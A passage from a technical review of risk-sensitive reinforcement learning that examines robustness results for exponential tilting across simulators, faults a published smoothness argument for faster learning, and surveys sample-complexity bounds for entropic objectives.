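They trained each agent with three seeds and tested the one with the best validation score. This suits a user who can also train several seeds and pick the best, but it hides variation between training runs. That variation was considerable at large |β|, where some seeds converged to a good policy and others did not. Beyond β = −2, robustness declined and eventually collapsed.

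### Tilting across simulators

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines exponential tilting with varied simulators. Its method, RAPO, sets a KL budget for each transition, as does *DR-SAC* (2025). For each state and action, RAPO samples next states from simulators with different physical parameters and tilts the samples towards states with low values. A small network predicts how strong the tilt must be to use up the budget. RAPO also tilts the choice of simulator, so that the agent trains more often on those where it does badly.

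In Cart-Pole, each action has only one possible next state, which is a problem for the plain objective. Simulators with different masses solve this by providing several possible next states, so the tilt can favour the physics that causes the agent most trouble.

Kim and Sreenath compared RAPO with four methods:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for ordinary training.
- PPO with domain randomisation draws the simulator's physical parameters at random during training.
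- Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second agent to disturb the first.
- EPOpt trains on the worst episodes from a collection of simulators.

All the methods had the same number of training rollouts and networks of the same size. The main test used Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Kim and Sreenath scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value, with five seeds per setting. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO's returns were close to PPO's. Outside that range, PPO's returns collapsed and domain randomisation only slowed the decline, while RAPO's returns fell modestly. RARL was unstable and EPOpt was overcautious. On three other simulated robots, RAPO again outperformed domain randomisation, which outperformed PPO.

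Kim and Sreenath tested which parts of RAPO mattered by removing the network that sets the tilt, the tilted choice of simulators, or both. Removing both leaves PPO trained on uniformly chosen simulators, and this version's performance fell most steeply outside the training range. The comparison is the best evidence here that exponential weighting can improve robustness beyond what domain randomisation achieves alone. Kim and Sreenath plot the results as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

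They give numbers for a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor has to carry a payload, hung from a cable, along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. In the altered test, the payload weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was 1 m long and the random forces could be twice as large as in training.

| Method | Tracking error, training conditions | Tracking error, altered conditions | Crashes, altered conditions |
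|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO had by far the lowest error in the altered conditions and lost almost no accuracy in the training conditions. The errors cover only episodes without a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look better than they were, so RAPO's real advantage may be larger.

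The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the actual number of episodes is unclear. If RAPO completed 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, which is above the 12% reported for domain randomisation.

RAPO also used the simulator more than the domain-randomised agent did for the same number of rollouts, because it samples extra next states for its training targets, 16 per transition in one reported configuration. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that RAPO needs more computation. A domain-randomised agent with the same total number of simulator steps might have narrowed the gap.

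RAPO's success therefore supports exponential weighting across a range of plausible simulators. It is weak evidence for training on J_β in a single simulator, because RAPO varies the strength of the tilt from state to state and gets much of its information from the other simulators.

### A test procedure

A test of the exponential objective needs a task in which avoiding risk means giving up some return, such as a cliff grid where the safe route is longer. Cart-Pole has no such trade-off, so it is useful as a control. If risk-averse agents are more robust in both tasks, the cause is probably something common to the training in both.

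The procedure could then be as follows:

1. Include ordinary training with a well-chosen baseline, domain randomisation and entropy regularisation. If the simulator allows it, also combine domain randomisation with the exponential objective, so that the effects of the two can be told apart.
2. Give every method the same number of environment steps, and count extra simulator steps. Episodes are a poor unit, because a Cart-Pole agent that balances for 200 steps gets ten times as much experience per episode as one that drops the pole after 20.
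3. Try the same number of hyperparameter settings for each method, and count β as a hyperparameter. Fix the selection rule in advance, then discard the tuning runs and train new agents with fresh seeds.
4. Train at least 30 agents per method. If a tenth of runs produce a fragile agent, the chance of missing them all falls from 35% with ten runs to 4% with 30.
5. Test every agent on a grid of changed environments that played no part in tuning. Vary each parameter in both directions, include some combinations, and extend the grid until every method fails.
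6. Save the undiscounted return of every episode together with its agent and environment. Compute the mean, the failure rate and CVaR_0.1 for each agent separately, then plot how they vary between agents. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole agents, because episodes of the same agent are not independent evidence about the method.

Such a test could check the theory's predictions for policies A and B. Ordinary training should find A, which returns 10 unless it fails, and risk-averse training at β = −0.2 should find B, which always returns 8. If the test varies A's failure rate from 5% to 40%, A should have the higher mean return when the rate is below 20%, and B should have the higher mean when it is above 20%. The risk-averse agent's mean return should be one point lower than the ordinary agent's at 10%, the failure rate in training, and two points higher at 40%.

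Departures from this pattern are also informative. If the risk-averse agent has the higher mean even at 10%, ordinary training has failed to find A. If the two agents perform equally everywhere, they have probably learned the same policy. If the risk-averse agent's J_β in the training environment is no higher than the ordinary agent's, any extra robustness probably does not come from the objective.

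## Checking claims of faster learning

Some users might choose the exponential objective because they expect it to need less training, regardless of its effect on robustness. In *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* (2024, revised 2025), Liu, Gupta and colleagues argue that risk-sensitive REINFORCE can converge in fewer updates than ordinary REINFORCE, and they test the claim on three tasks. Their mathematical argument fails because it relies on an inequality that no β satisfies. The learning curves do show a difference, but it needs another explanation.

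### The argument from smoothness

The argument uses the exponential objective without the logarithm, (1/β) E[exp(βR)]. Liu and colleagues ask how many updates it takes to get close to a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to the policy parameters is zero. "Close" means that the expected length of the gradient is at most a tolerance ε.

Whether an exponential objective speeds up learning depends on the smoothness constant L. If the parameters move a small distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. When L is large, the gradient can change quickly, so only small steps are safe and training may take longer.

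The noise in the gradient estimates matters too. Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, proposed a flexible assumption about it, and Yuan, Gower and Lazaric (2021), in *A general sample complexity analysis of vanilla policy gradient*, applied an assumption of this kind to ordinary policy gradients. The average squared length of the estimated gradient may be at most 2A times the gap to the best objective value, plus B times the squared length of the true gradient, plus C. The number of updates T is then sufficient if

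T ≥ (12δ₀L/ε²) · max{B, 12δ₀A/ε², 2C/ε²},

where δ₀ is the gap to the best value at the start of training.

Liu and colleagues describe this as order ε⁻², the same as for ordinary REINFORCE. That is correct for exact gradients, where A and C are zero. But an agent that estimates gradients from a few episodes generally has a positive C, which makes the last term grow as ε⁻⁴. Halving the tolerance then takes 16 times as many updates instead of four. Khaled and Richtárik describe ε⁻⁴ as the optimal rate for finding a stationary point with noisy gradients.

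The sufficient number of updates has the same order for both objectives, so any advantage has to come from the constants. Liu and colleagues use the same δ₀, A, B and C for both and compare only the smoothness constants, L for the mean return and L_β for the exponential objective. If L_β is smaller than L, fewer updates are sufficient for the exponential objective. This would not prove that it trains faster, because either method may need far fewer updates than its bound.

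### An inequality with no solution

For the mean return, Liu and colleagues derive

L = r_max (F₁² + F₂)/(1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest reward, and F₁ and F₂ limit the first and second derivatives of log π. To get a smaller constant for the exponential objective, they assume that some β satisfies

(1/|β|) exp(|β|x) < x

for every episode, where x is the sum of the absolute discounted rewards. Multiplying both sides by |β| and writing y for |β|x turns this into exp(y) < y. No number satisfies this, since exp(y) is always at least 1 + y.

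The ratio of the two sides, exp(y)/y, is supposed to equal L_β/L. Its minimum is e ≈ 2.72, at y = 1. Liu and colleagues give the minimum as β²e, which is below 1 whenever |β| is less than about 0.61. At β = −0.1, their formula gives 0.027, which would make the bound 37 times smaller, but the correct ratio makes it at least 2.7 times larger. For a Cart-Pole episode with a discounted return of 87, the ratio at this β is about 690.

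The wrong minimum comes from an earlier version of the paper. In 2024, Liu and colleagues weighted episodes by β exp(βR) instead of (1/β) exp(βR). The ratio was then |β| exp(|β|x)/x, whose minimum is β²e. They later changed the objective but kept this minimum, and one line of the 2025 appendix still contains the old weight.

The mistake is also visible in the units. β has units of one over reward, so β²e is not a pure number and cannot be the ratio of two smoothness constants in the same units. For the same reason, a fixed limit such as |β| < 0.61 cannot be right for every task.

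Even under the 2024 scaling, the condition fails for some episodes. At β = −0.1 it fails when x exceeds about 65, as it does in every Cart-Pole episode that lasts 200 steps. It also fails when x is zero, as in every unsuccessful episode of a task that rewards only success.

A risk-averse agent with positive rewards might still have a smaller smoothness constant. The inequality uses exp(|β|x), but such an agent's weights contain exp(−|β|x), and exp(−y)/y is below 1 when y is above 0.57. The proof would need further changes, because it rearranges a sum over steps in a way that is valid for rewards but not for their exponentials. It would also have to account for the scale of the objective.

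### Scale is not speed

Multiplying the ordinary objective by 0.01 shrinks the gap δ₀, the constant L and every gradient by a factor of 100. With exact gradients and a fixed ε, the bound on the number of updates then falls by a factor of 10,000.

The agent does not learn any faster, though. The largest safe step size is inversely proportional to L, so it grows by a factor of 100, and multiplying it by the smaller gradient gives the same update as before. The tolerance ε must also shrink by a factor of 100 to describe the same policies, which returns the bound to its original value.

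The 2024 objective is β² times the 2025 objective. At β = −0.1 that factor is 0.01, so the smoothness constant in the 2024 version was smaller partly because the objective was scaled down.

The scale of the exponential objective also changes during training. In Cart-Pole with γ = 0.99, an episode of 200 steps has a discounted return of about 87. At β = −0.1, the episode's weight in the exact gradient is −0.0017, compared with 87 in ordinary REINFORCE. High returns alone can therefore make the gradient small.

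For example, suppose an agent picks a policy that always returns 90 with probability p, and otherwise picks one that always returns 80. The gradient of the mean return with respect to p is 10. At β = −0.1, the gradient of (1/β) E[exp(βR)] is only 0.0021. If a gradient below 0.01 counts as nearly stationary, every value of p qualifies, including p = 0, where the agent always picks the worse policy. Restoring the logarithm, which gives (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], raises the gradient to between 6 and 17.

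Even when scale is not the problem, a small gradient of the exponential objective is weak evidence about the mean return. At β ≈ −0.151, policies A and B have the same J_β, so the gradient of J_β is zero for every mixture of the two, but the gradient of the mean return is still 1, in favour of A. Since the two objectives can have different stationary points, comparing how quickly their gradients shrink does not show which agent learns faster.

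### What the optimiser does with scale

Liu and colleagues trained their agents with Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to be insensitive to the scale of the gradient. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each parameter, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If every gradient is 100 times as large, both parts of the fraction grow by the same factor and the step stays the same. (The formula also contains a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸, which matters only when gradients are extremely small.)

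Adam therefore removes most of the effect of a constant factor such as β², but it adapts slowly when the scale changes during training. With the default settings, it averages squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000 updates, whereas a Cart-Pole run in these experiments has only 200. If the gradient has length 1 for the first 100 updates and 0.01 for the next 100, always in the same direction, the last step is only about 1.5% as long as the early ones.

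If the exponential weights shrink as the agent improves, Adam may make smaller changes to a policy as it gets better. This would make the learning curve steadier, but ordinary REINFORCE could get the same benefit from a learning rate that falls over time. The effect may have been weak in these experiments because Liu and colleagues used the reward-to-go shortcut, which gives the last actions of an episode large weights even when the return is high.

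### The three experiments

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary REINFORCE with risk-averse versions on Cart-Pole, MiniGrid (a set of simple grid worlds) and a robot navigation task. Each update used ten episodes, and the learning rate was 0.001.

| Task | β | Training episodes | Step limit | Reported result of risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | −0.01, −0.1, −1, −10 | 2,000 | 200 | Steadier at −0.01; faster and with higher returns at −0.1 |
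| Robot navigation | −0.5, −1, −5 | 10,000 | 500 | Steadier, faster and with higher returns at −0.5 and −1; slow at −5 |
| MiniGrid | −0.1, −0.5, −10 | 8,000 | 200 | Less variable at −0.1 and −0.5; oscillating at −10 |

The Cart-Pole result is the clearest evidence of faster learning. Over ten runs, the ordinary agent's average learning curve was unstable, while the agent with β = −0.1 learned faster and reached higher returns. Noorani and colleagues saw a similar difference with their actor-critic, which needed 5,000 episodes in its risk-neutral version and 2,000 in its risk-sensitive one.

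In the navigation task, a robot that can move in any direction must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It controls its speed in small increments and gets more reward the closer it is to the goal. Over ten runs, the ordinary agent's returns oscillated strongly. The risk-averse agents followed smoother paths and kept farther from the obstacle, especially when β was more negative. At β = −5, the agent needed more episodes to reach its best performance, which Liu and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

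The agent's caution may be a response to its own random actions, which can cause collisions near obstacles. The rewards in this task include a factor of 10⁻⁴, so a β of −0.5 here is not comparable with the same value in Cart-Pole.

In MiniGrid, the agent starts at a random place in an empty room and gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. The best route from each starting place is the same for every β. The 2024 version of the paper reported, from three random seeds, that the ordinary agent's learning curve settled after about 7,300 episodes, compared with 4,000 at β = −0.1 and 3,000 at −0.2 and −0.5. In the 2025 version, Liu and colleagues write that the acceleration was "not pronounced" and emphasise the smaller variation instead.

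Liu and colleagues also report that the gradient shrank faster at β = −0.1 and −0.5 than in ordinary training, which they take as a sign of faster convergence. This comparison has the scale problem, and it seems to use the 2024 scaling. With the 2025 formula, each action in a failed MiniGrid episode has a weight of −10 at β = −0.1 and −0.1 at β = −10. The 2024 formula swaps these two weights, so it fits the large gradients they found at β = −10 much better.

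The paper attributes the failure at β = −10 to large gradients, but Adam would largely cancel a constant factor in the gradients. The relative weights of the actions explain the failure better. At β = −10, an action followed by a discounted reward of 0.5 has less than 1% of the weight of an action in a failed episode, so a few failures can determine almost the whole update.

The comparison with ordinary REINFORCE has two other weaknesses. The version Liu and colleagues describe has no baseline. They also used the same learning rate throughout, and a rate that works well with one set of weights may work badly with another. The curves therefore support only the claim that, with these settings, moderately risk-averse REINFORCE learned Cart-Pole and the navigation task faster than REINFORCE without a baseline.

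### How the weights could speed up learning

A real speed-up could come from the relative weights of different episodes, which a change of scale does not affect. For example, in a batch of ten Cart-Pole episodes, an agent might balance the pole for 200 steps in nine episodes and drop it after 20 steps in the other. The discounted return is about 87 for each long episode and 18 for the short one.

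| Weighting | Share of the total weight on the failed episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary REINFORCE without a baseline | 2% |
| Ordinary REINFORCE with the batch mean as baseline | 50% |
| Exact exponential weights at β = −0.1 | 99% |

Without a baseline, the nine successes dominate the update. Their returns are nearly the same, so they contain little information about which actions were better. The update mostly reinforces whatever random actions the agent took, and a large update of this kind can damage a policy that already works. With exponential weights, the update barely changes the probabilities of the actions in the successes and makes the actions in the failed episode less likely. This might make learning faster and steadier once failures are uncommon.

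A baseline has part of the same effect because it gives the successes small positive weights and the failure a large negative one. If the comparison omits the baseline, the exponential objective may get credit for correcting a weakness that users already know how to fix.

### Neglect of successful episodes

Concentrating on failures can also slow learning, because the agent may ignore the episodes that show how to avoid them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this "blindness to success". The paper studies CVaR training, in which the agent usually plays a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst few percent.

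Their main example is a maze with a short and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32 points. In 20% of episodes, a guard watches the short path and imposes an exponentially distributed penalty with a mean of 32 points. The short path has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at the 5% level.

Standard CVaR training failed to learn the long path. The agent took this path in up to half of the episodes in a training batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes all ended without reaching the guard or the target, and all had a return of −32. The method weights each episode by the distance of its return from the 5% threshold, so these episodes had zero weight and the gradient was zero.

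Greenberg and colleagues prove that larger batches do not solve the problem. Suppose a quarter of all episodes share the lowest possible return, and the algorithm trains on the worst 5% of episodes in each batch of 400. The probability that it trains on any episode with a higher return during a million updates is below 10⁻⁷. In a driving task, standard CVaR training ended with a worse CVaR than ordinary training.

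The remedy begins with ordinary training on all episodes and gradually narrows it to the worst ones. It also makes difficult conditions, such as a guard that imposes a large penalty, more common during training. In the maze, the agent learned the short path when training used only the gradual schedule, and it failed to learn from its successful episodes when training used only the more frequent difficult conditions. It learned the long path when training combined the two.

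Standard CVaR training at the 5% level discards 95% of episodes. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps them all, replaces every return above a cap C with C, and maximises the mean of the capped returns. If C is the 5% quantile of returns under the policy with the highest CVaR, any policy that maximises this mean also has the highest CVaR. The algorithm has to estimate C during training. Mead and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed the methods they compared it with, measured against the number of steps the agents took.

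For negative β, the exponential objective resembles a smooth version of this cap. The utility (exp(βR) − 1)/β never exceeds 1/|β|. At β = −0.1, returns of 10, 50 and 87 have utilities of 6.3, 9.93 and 9.998. Every improvement still raises the utility, so a tie among the worst episodes does not remove the gradient the way it does in CVaR training. But improving a return from 50 to 87 adds less than 0.07. While some episodes still fail early, the agent may make little progress on those that already go fairly well.

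Return Capping also suggests a way to avoid the error in the reward-to-go shortcut. Mead and colleagues replace each reward with the increase in the capped running total, so the new rewards add up to the capped return. For the exponential objective, each reward can become the increase in (exp(β × running total) − 1)/β, where the running total includes any discounting. The new rewards then add up to the utility of the full return, so the algorithm can validly use the reward-to-go.

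### Separating the weights from the step size

An experiment can test these explanations by controlling the direction and the length of each update separately. It should use plain gradient ascent, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient differently. At each update, the algorithm computes a gradient estimate, rescales it to length 1 and multiplies it by a length chosen in advance.

The direction can come from either the exact exponential weights or the ordinary weights, with a good baseline in both cases. The length can either stay constant or follow a schedule recorded from earlier exponential training with Adam. This gives four combinations:

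| Direction | Length | What faster learning than in the first row would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Constant | (reference) |
| Ordinary | Recorded schedule | The step sizes matter |
| Exponential | Constant | The relative weights of episodes matter |
| Exponential | Recorded schedule | Either or both matter; compare with the two rows above |

The tuning runs for each combination should include several multiples of its step length. Multiplying one of the objectives by 100 should not change the results, because the algorithm rescales every gradient. If the results do change, the code has a scale problem.

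The measure of learning speed has to be comparable across values of β. The gradient norm is unsuitable because its scale depends on β. In Cart-Pole, the measure could be the number of environment steps until the agent first averages at least 180 balanced steps in test episodes and then stays above that level for the next ten tests. The test episodes should be separate from training so that a lucky training batch does not count as success.

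The experiment also needs a task where success is rare at first, such as the maze, to test whether neglecting successes slows learning. One group of agents could train in the maze at a fixed negative β, while another starts with β near zero and gradually lowers it to the same value. If the second group finds the long path sooner, the fixed β probably gave too little weight to early successes. If the second group settles on the short path instead, the gradual schedule has the same weakness that Greenberg and colleagues found in theirs.

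## How many samples the objective needs in the worst case

Suppose a policy returns 20 in almost every episode but fails and returns 0 with probability exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The failure lowers the mean return by only 0.0009, but at β = −0.5 it lowers J_β by 1.39, from 20 to 18.61. An agent trained on the exponential objective therefore has to observe the failure or play enough episodes to rule it out, while an agent that maximises its mean return can ignore it.

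The risky policy has a higher J_β than a policy that always returns 19 only if it fails less than once in about 34,000 episodes. After 22,000 episodes, the agent still has a 37% chance of having seen no failures. Estimating J_β with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million episodes, while estimating the mean that precisely takes two episodes.

The number of episodes depends on the variance of exp(βR) divided by its squared mean, which is about 5,500 here. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, build their analysis on this ratio. It equals the χ² divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, of the tilted distribution from the actual one. For returns between 0 and G, the ratio is at most Φ(|β|G)/4, where

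Φ(x) = eˣ + e⁻ˣ − 2.

With |β|G = 10, the limit is 5,506, so the example is almost the worst case. A much rarer failure would hardly change J_β, and a much more common one would take few samples to find.

### Regret and the first bounds

Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. (Here ε is an accuracy, not the size of a change in the environment.) Regret instead adds up what the agent loses while it learns. Over K episodes, with policy πₖ in episode k, it is

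Regret(K) = Σₖ [J_β(best policy) − J_β(πₖ)].

The regret of an agent that never improves grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. If regret grows only as √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first regret bounds for the exponential objective. They studied episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, no discounting and unknown transition probabilities. The agent averages exp(β(r + V(s′))) over its experience of each state and action, then adjusts the average in favour of actions it has rarely tried. For negative β, this means subtracting a bonus, because a smaller average of exponentials corresponds to a higher value.

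Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, and T = KH the total number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of one of their two algorithms is at most of order

λ(|β|H²) √(H³S²AT), where λ(u) = (e³ᵘ − 1)/u.

They also proved that on some problems every algorithm has a regret of at least order

((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) √(T log T).

At H = 20 and β = −0.5, the exponential in the lower bound is e⁵, or 148, while the one in the upper bound is e⁶⁰⁰. Fei and colleagues point out that J_β always lies between 0 and H in this setting, so regret can never exceed KH, whatever β is. The exponential growth therefore does not come from the scale of J_β.

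The H² in the upper bound comes from errors that compound from step to step. *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this compounding by analysing the Bellman equation in its exponential form, without taking logarithms at each step. As Essakine and Vernade restate it, the new bound is of order ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) √(H²S²AK). In the example, the exponential falls from e⁶⁰⁰ to e¹⁰, which is still larger than the lower bound's e⁵.

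### Matching bounds for whole episodes

Essakine and Vernade closed this gap in 2026. For small ε, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the highest J_β after a number of episodes of order

SAH Φ(|β|G)/(β²ε²),

where G is the largest return that any episode can produce. They also constructed problems in which every algorithm needs this many episodes, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

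Using G instead of H makes the exponential factor much smaller when rewards are sparse. For example, if a 500-step episode contains at most one reward of 1, then G is 1. At β = −1, the exponential factor is Φ(1), or 1.09, whereas a bound based on H would contain e⁵⁰⁰.

Their regret bound has a leading term of order √(SAHK Φ(|β|G))/|β|, and they sketch a lower bound of the same order. For large |β|G, the square root of Φ is about exp(|β|G/2), so the exponent in regret bounds is half that in sample-complexity bounds. Both kinds of bound describe the same difficulty, because the accuracy ε achievable after K episodes is proportional to √(Φ/K), and a loss of about ε per episode adds up over K episodes to a regret proportional to √(ΦK).

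The bounds match in growth rate, but they are poor guides to actual training times. The constant in the proof of the upper bound is above 10²⁸. The regret bound also has a second term, of order exp(|β|H)S²AH/|β|, which exceeds the leading term until K reaches roughly exp(|β|H)S³AH. With 10 states, two actions, H = 20 and β = −0.5, this threshold is about 900 million episodes. In a test problem with eight states, however, the algorithm had lower regret than several earlier ones at every β tested, and its advantage grew with |β|.

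### Sampling from a generative model

An agent that learns from episodes must reach a state before it can learn what happens there. A generative model removes this difficulty by simulating a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The agent still can't choose the outcome, so rare failures are also rare in its samples.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* analyses a simple algorithm for this setting. The algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, and plans as if these estimates were correct. The objective is recursive entropic risk, which applies the exponential formula at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so 1/(1 − γ) replaces G. The paper's upper bound on the number of samples contains exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)),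 and its lower bound contains exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.95 and β = −0.5, these factors are about 485 million and 22,000.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) removed the extra exponential without changing the algorithm. The earlier proof used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of a random variable, here exp(βV(s′)). The new proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance. When failures are rare, the variance is far smaller than the maximum its range allows.

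In the opening example, guaranteeing an error in J_β of at most about 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 90 billion episodes using Hoeffding's inequality and about 17 million using Bernstein's. Both numbers are for the same estimate, so they differ only because Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound on its error.

### Fixed data and endless processes

In offline learning, the agent has to use a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Bahrami and colleagues studied recursive entropic risk in this setting in November 2026. They assume that the dataset consists of independent transitions and measure its coverage by

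C = max over s and a of min{d*(s, a), 1/S} / d_b(s, a).

Here d*(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, and d_b(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. With 10 states, an action that takes up 5% of the optimal policy's time but only 0.1% of the data makes C at least 50. If the data contain no examples of an action the optimal policy takes, C is infinite. The algorithm lowers the estimated rewards of actions that are rare in the data, so that it does not choose an action just because the data contain none of its failures.

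The upper bound from Bahrami and colleagues also grows as 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest share of time that the optimal policy spends in any state. The shares for all S states sum to one, so d_min is at most 1/S. The factor 1/d_min therefore multiplies the bound by at least S, although they describe the dependence on S as optimal.

Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, consider processes that run for ever. Their objective is the long-run average exponential cost, which is the growth rate that Moharrami and colleagues minimised, divided by α. For a fixed policy, the values satisfy

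λV(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′)V(s′),

where M contains the transition probabilities multiplied by the exponentials of α times the costs, and (1/α) log λ is the long-run cost. Power iteration solves such an equation by multiplying a vector by M again and again, rescaling it each time so that it neither overflows nor vanishes. Since the agent does not know M, it estimates each product from part of one long run, which adds noise.

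Mirza and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed is of order 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Those constants can still contain an exponential. One of them includes the largest possible growth in a single multiplication, raised to the power m − 1, where m is the number of multiplications after which errors are certain to shrink. That growth can be as high as exp(α × highest cost).

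The table leaves out logarithmic factors and applies when ε is small. Φ stands for Φ(|β|G) in the first row and Φ(|β|/(1 − γ)) in the next three.

| Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| J_β, learned from whole episodes | SAHΦ/(β²ε²) | SAHΦ/(β²ε²) | None |
| Recursive risk, generative model, learning the values | SAΦ/((1 − γ)²β²ε²) | SAΦ/(β²ε²) | 1/(1 − γ)² |
| Recursive risk, generative model, learning a policy | The bound above times min{S, 1/(1 − γ)²} | SAΦ/(β²ε²) | min{S, 1/(1 − γ)²}/(1 − γ)² |
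| Recursive risk, offline data | SCΦ/(d_min(1 − γ)²β²ε²) | SCΦ/((1 − γ)β²ε²) | 1/(d_min(1 − γ)) |
| Average exponential cost, one long run | 1/ε² times problem-dependent constants | – | – |

The generative-model lower bounds contain exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) − 3 instead of Φ, which is nearly the same when |β|/(1 − γ) is large. The bounds in the first row are in episodes, and the others are in single transitions. Only the first pair of bounds matches in every factor. With a generative model, the bounds for learning values differ only by a power of 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of 400 at γ = 0.95.

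### Why no algorithm can avoid the exponential

The lower bound in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* comes from a problem much like the opening example. With γ = 0.95, β = −0.5 and a required accuracy of ε = 0.04, the argument goes as follows:

1. In some state, every action has a reward of 0 and leads either to a good state, which pays 1 at every step for ever, or to a bad state, which pays nothing. The good state is worth 20.
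2. Consider two versions of this problem that differ only in how often one action leads to the bad state. The failure rate is about 1 in 22,000 in the first version and 1 in 26,500 in the second.
3. The action's value is 17.68 in the first version and 17.85 in the second. No single estimate is within 0.04 of both, so an algorithm that is accurate in both versions has to tell them apart.
4. The two failure rates differ by only 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Until the algorithm has sampled the action about 780,000 times, the standard error of the observed failure rate is larger than this difference.
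5. The formal proof compares how likely the same samples are in the two versions. With too few samples, an algorithm that is usually right in the first version will too often give the same answer in the second, where it is wrong. For δ = 0.01, the proof gives a minimum of about 61,000 samples.
6. Every other state and action can have its own unknown failure rate. Samples of one action contain no information about the others, so the total grows in proportion to SA.

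In general, the failure rate f in this construction is exp(−|β|/(1 − γ)), and the two versions' failure rates differ by an amount proportional to |β|εf. Telling the versions apart takes a number of samples proportional to f/(|β|εf)² = 1/(fβ²ε²). The exponential in the bound is therefore 1/f, the average number of samples between failures.

Essakine and Vernade use a similar argument for whole episodes. In their hard problem, the agent must leave a waiting state at the right step, follow the right path and then take the right action. There are on the order of SAH combinations, which explains the extra factor of H. For positive β, the proofs are the same except that the rare event is success instead of failure.

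The exponential sample requirement is less specific to this objective than it may seem. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) shows that for recursive CVaR with tail fraction τ, the correct dependence of the number of samples on τ is 1/τ². A tail fraction of exp(−10) would therefore multiply the number of samples by e²⁰. A user of CVaR chooses τ directly, whereas with the exponential objective, β and the range of returns W together determine how rare an event can be and still matter, roughly exp(−|β|W). A user who picks β without calculating this may ask for far more precision than intended.

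### As β goes to zero

The exponential penalty disappears smoothly as β approaches 0. Φ(x) is close to x² for small x, so Φ(|β|G)/β² tends to G², and the number of episodes in Essakine and Vernade's bounds tends to order SAHG²/ε². When G is proportional to H, this is SAH³/ε², the known optimal rate for the mean return. Dividing Φ(|β|G)/β² by G² gives the factor by which a given β increases the bound.

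| Product of β's absolute value and G | Cost relative to β = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 220 |
| 20 | 1.2 million |

Risk sensitivity therefore requires almost no extra samples, even in the worst case, when the product is at most about 2. The product is exactly 2 for policy A at β = −0.2, where A's failures already determine the choice between A and B.

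As β goes to zero, the generative-model upper bound for learning values tends to order SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), a factor of 1/(1 − γ) above the best possible rate for the mean return. The corresponding lower bound becomes vacuous once |β| is at most (1 − γ) log 3, or 0.055 at γ = 0.95. Learning still requires samples in this range, but the construction behind the bound sets the failure rate to exp(−|β|/(1 − γ)), which approaches 1 as β goes to zero, and an action that almost always fails leaves little to learn. Recovering the known lower bound for the mean would require a different construction.

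### Hard problems and easy benchmarks

None of this contradicts the faster learning that Noorani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues observed. The lower bounds count the samples that any algorithm needs to get close to the best value of the risk-sensitive objective in the hardest problem of a given size. The experiments measured how soon particular algorithms reached a good mean return in a few fairly easy problems. (The smoothness argument concerned yet another quantity, the number of updates.)

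Cart-Pole has none of the features that make the worst-case problems hard. Its transitions are deterministic, so one sample of a state and action reveals the next state exactly. The variance of exp(βR) is zero for a policy that never drops the pole.

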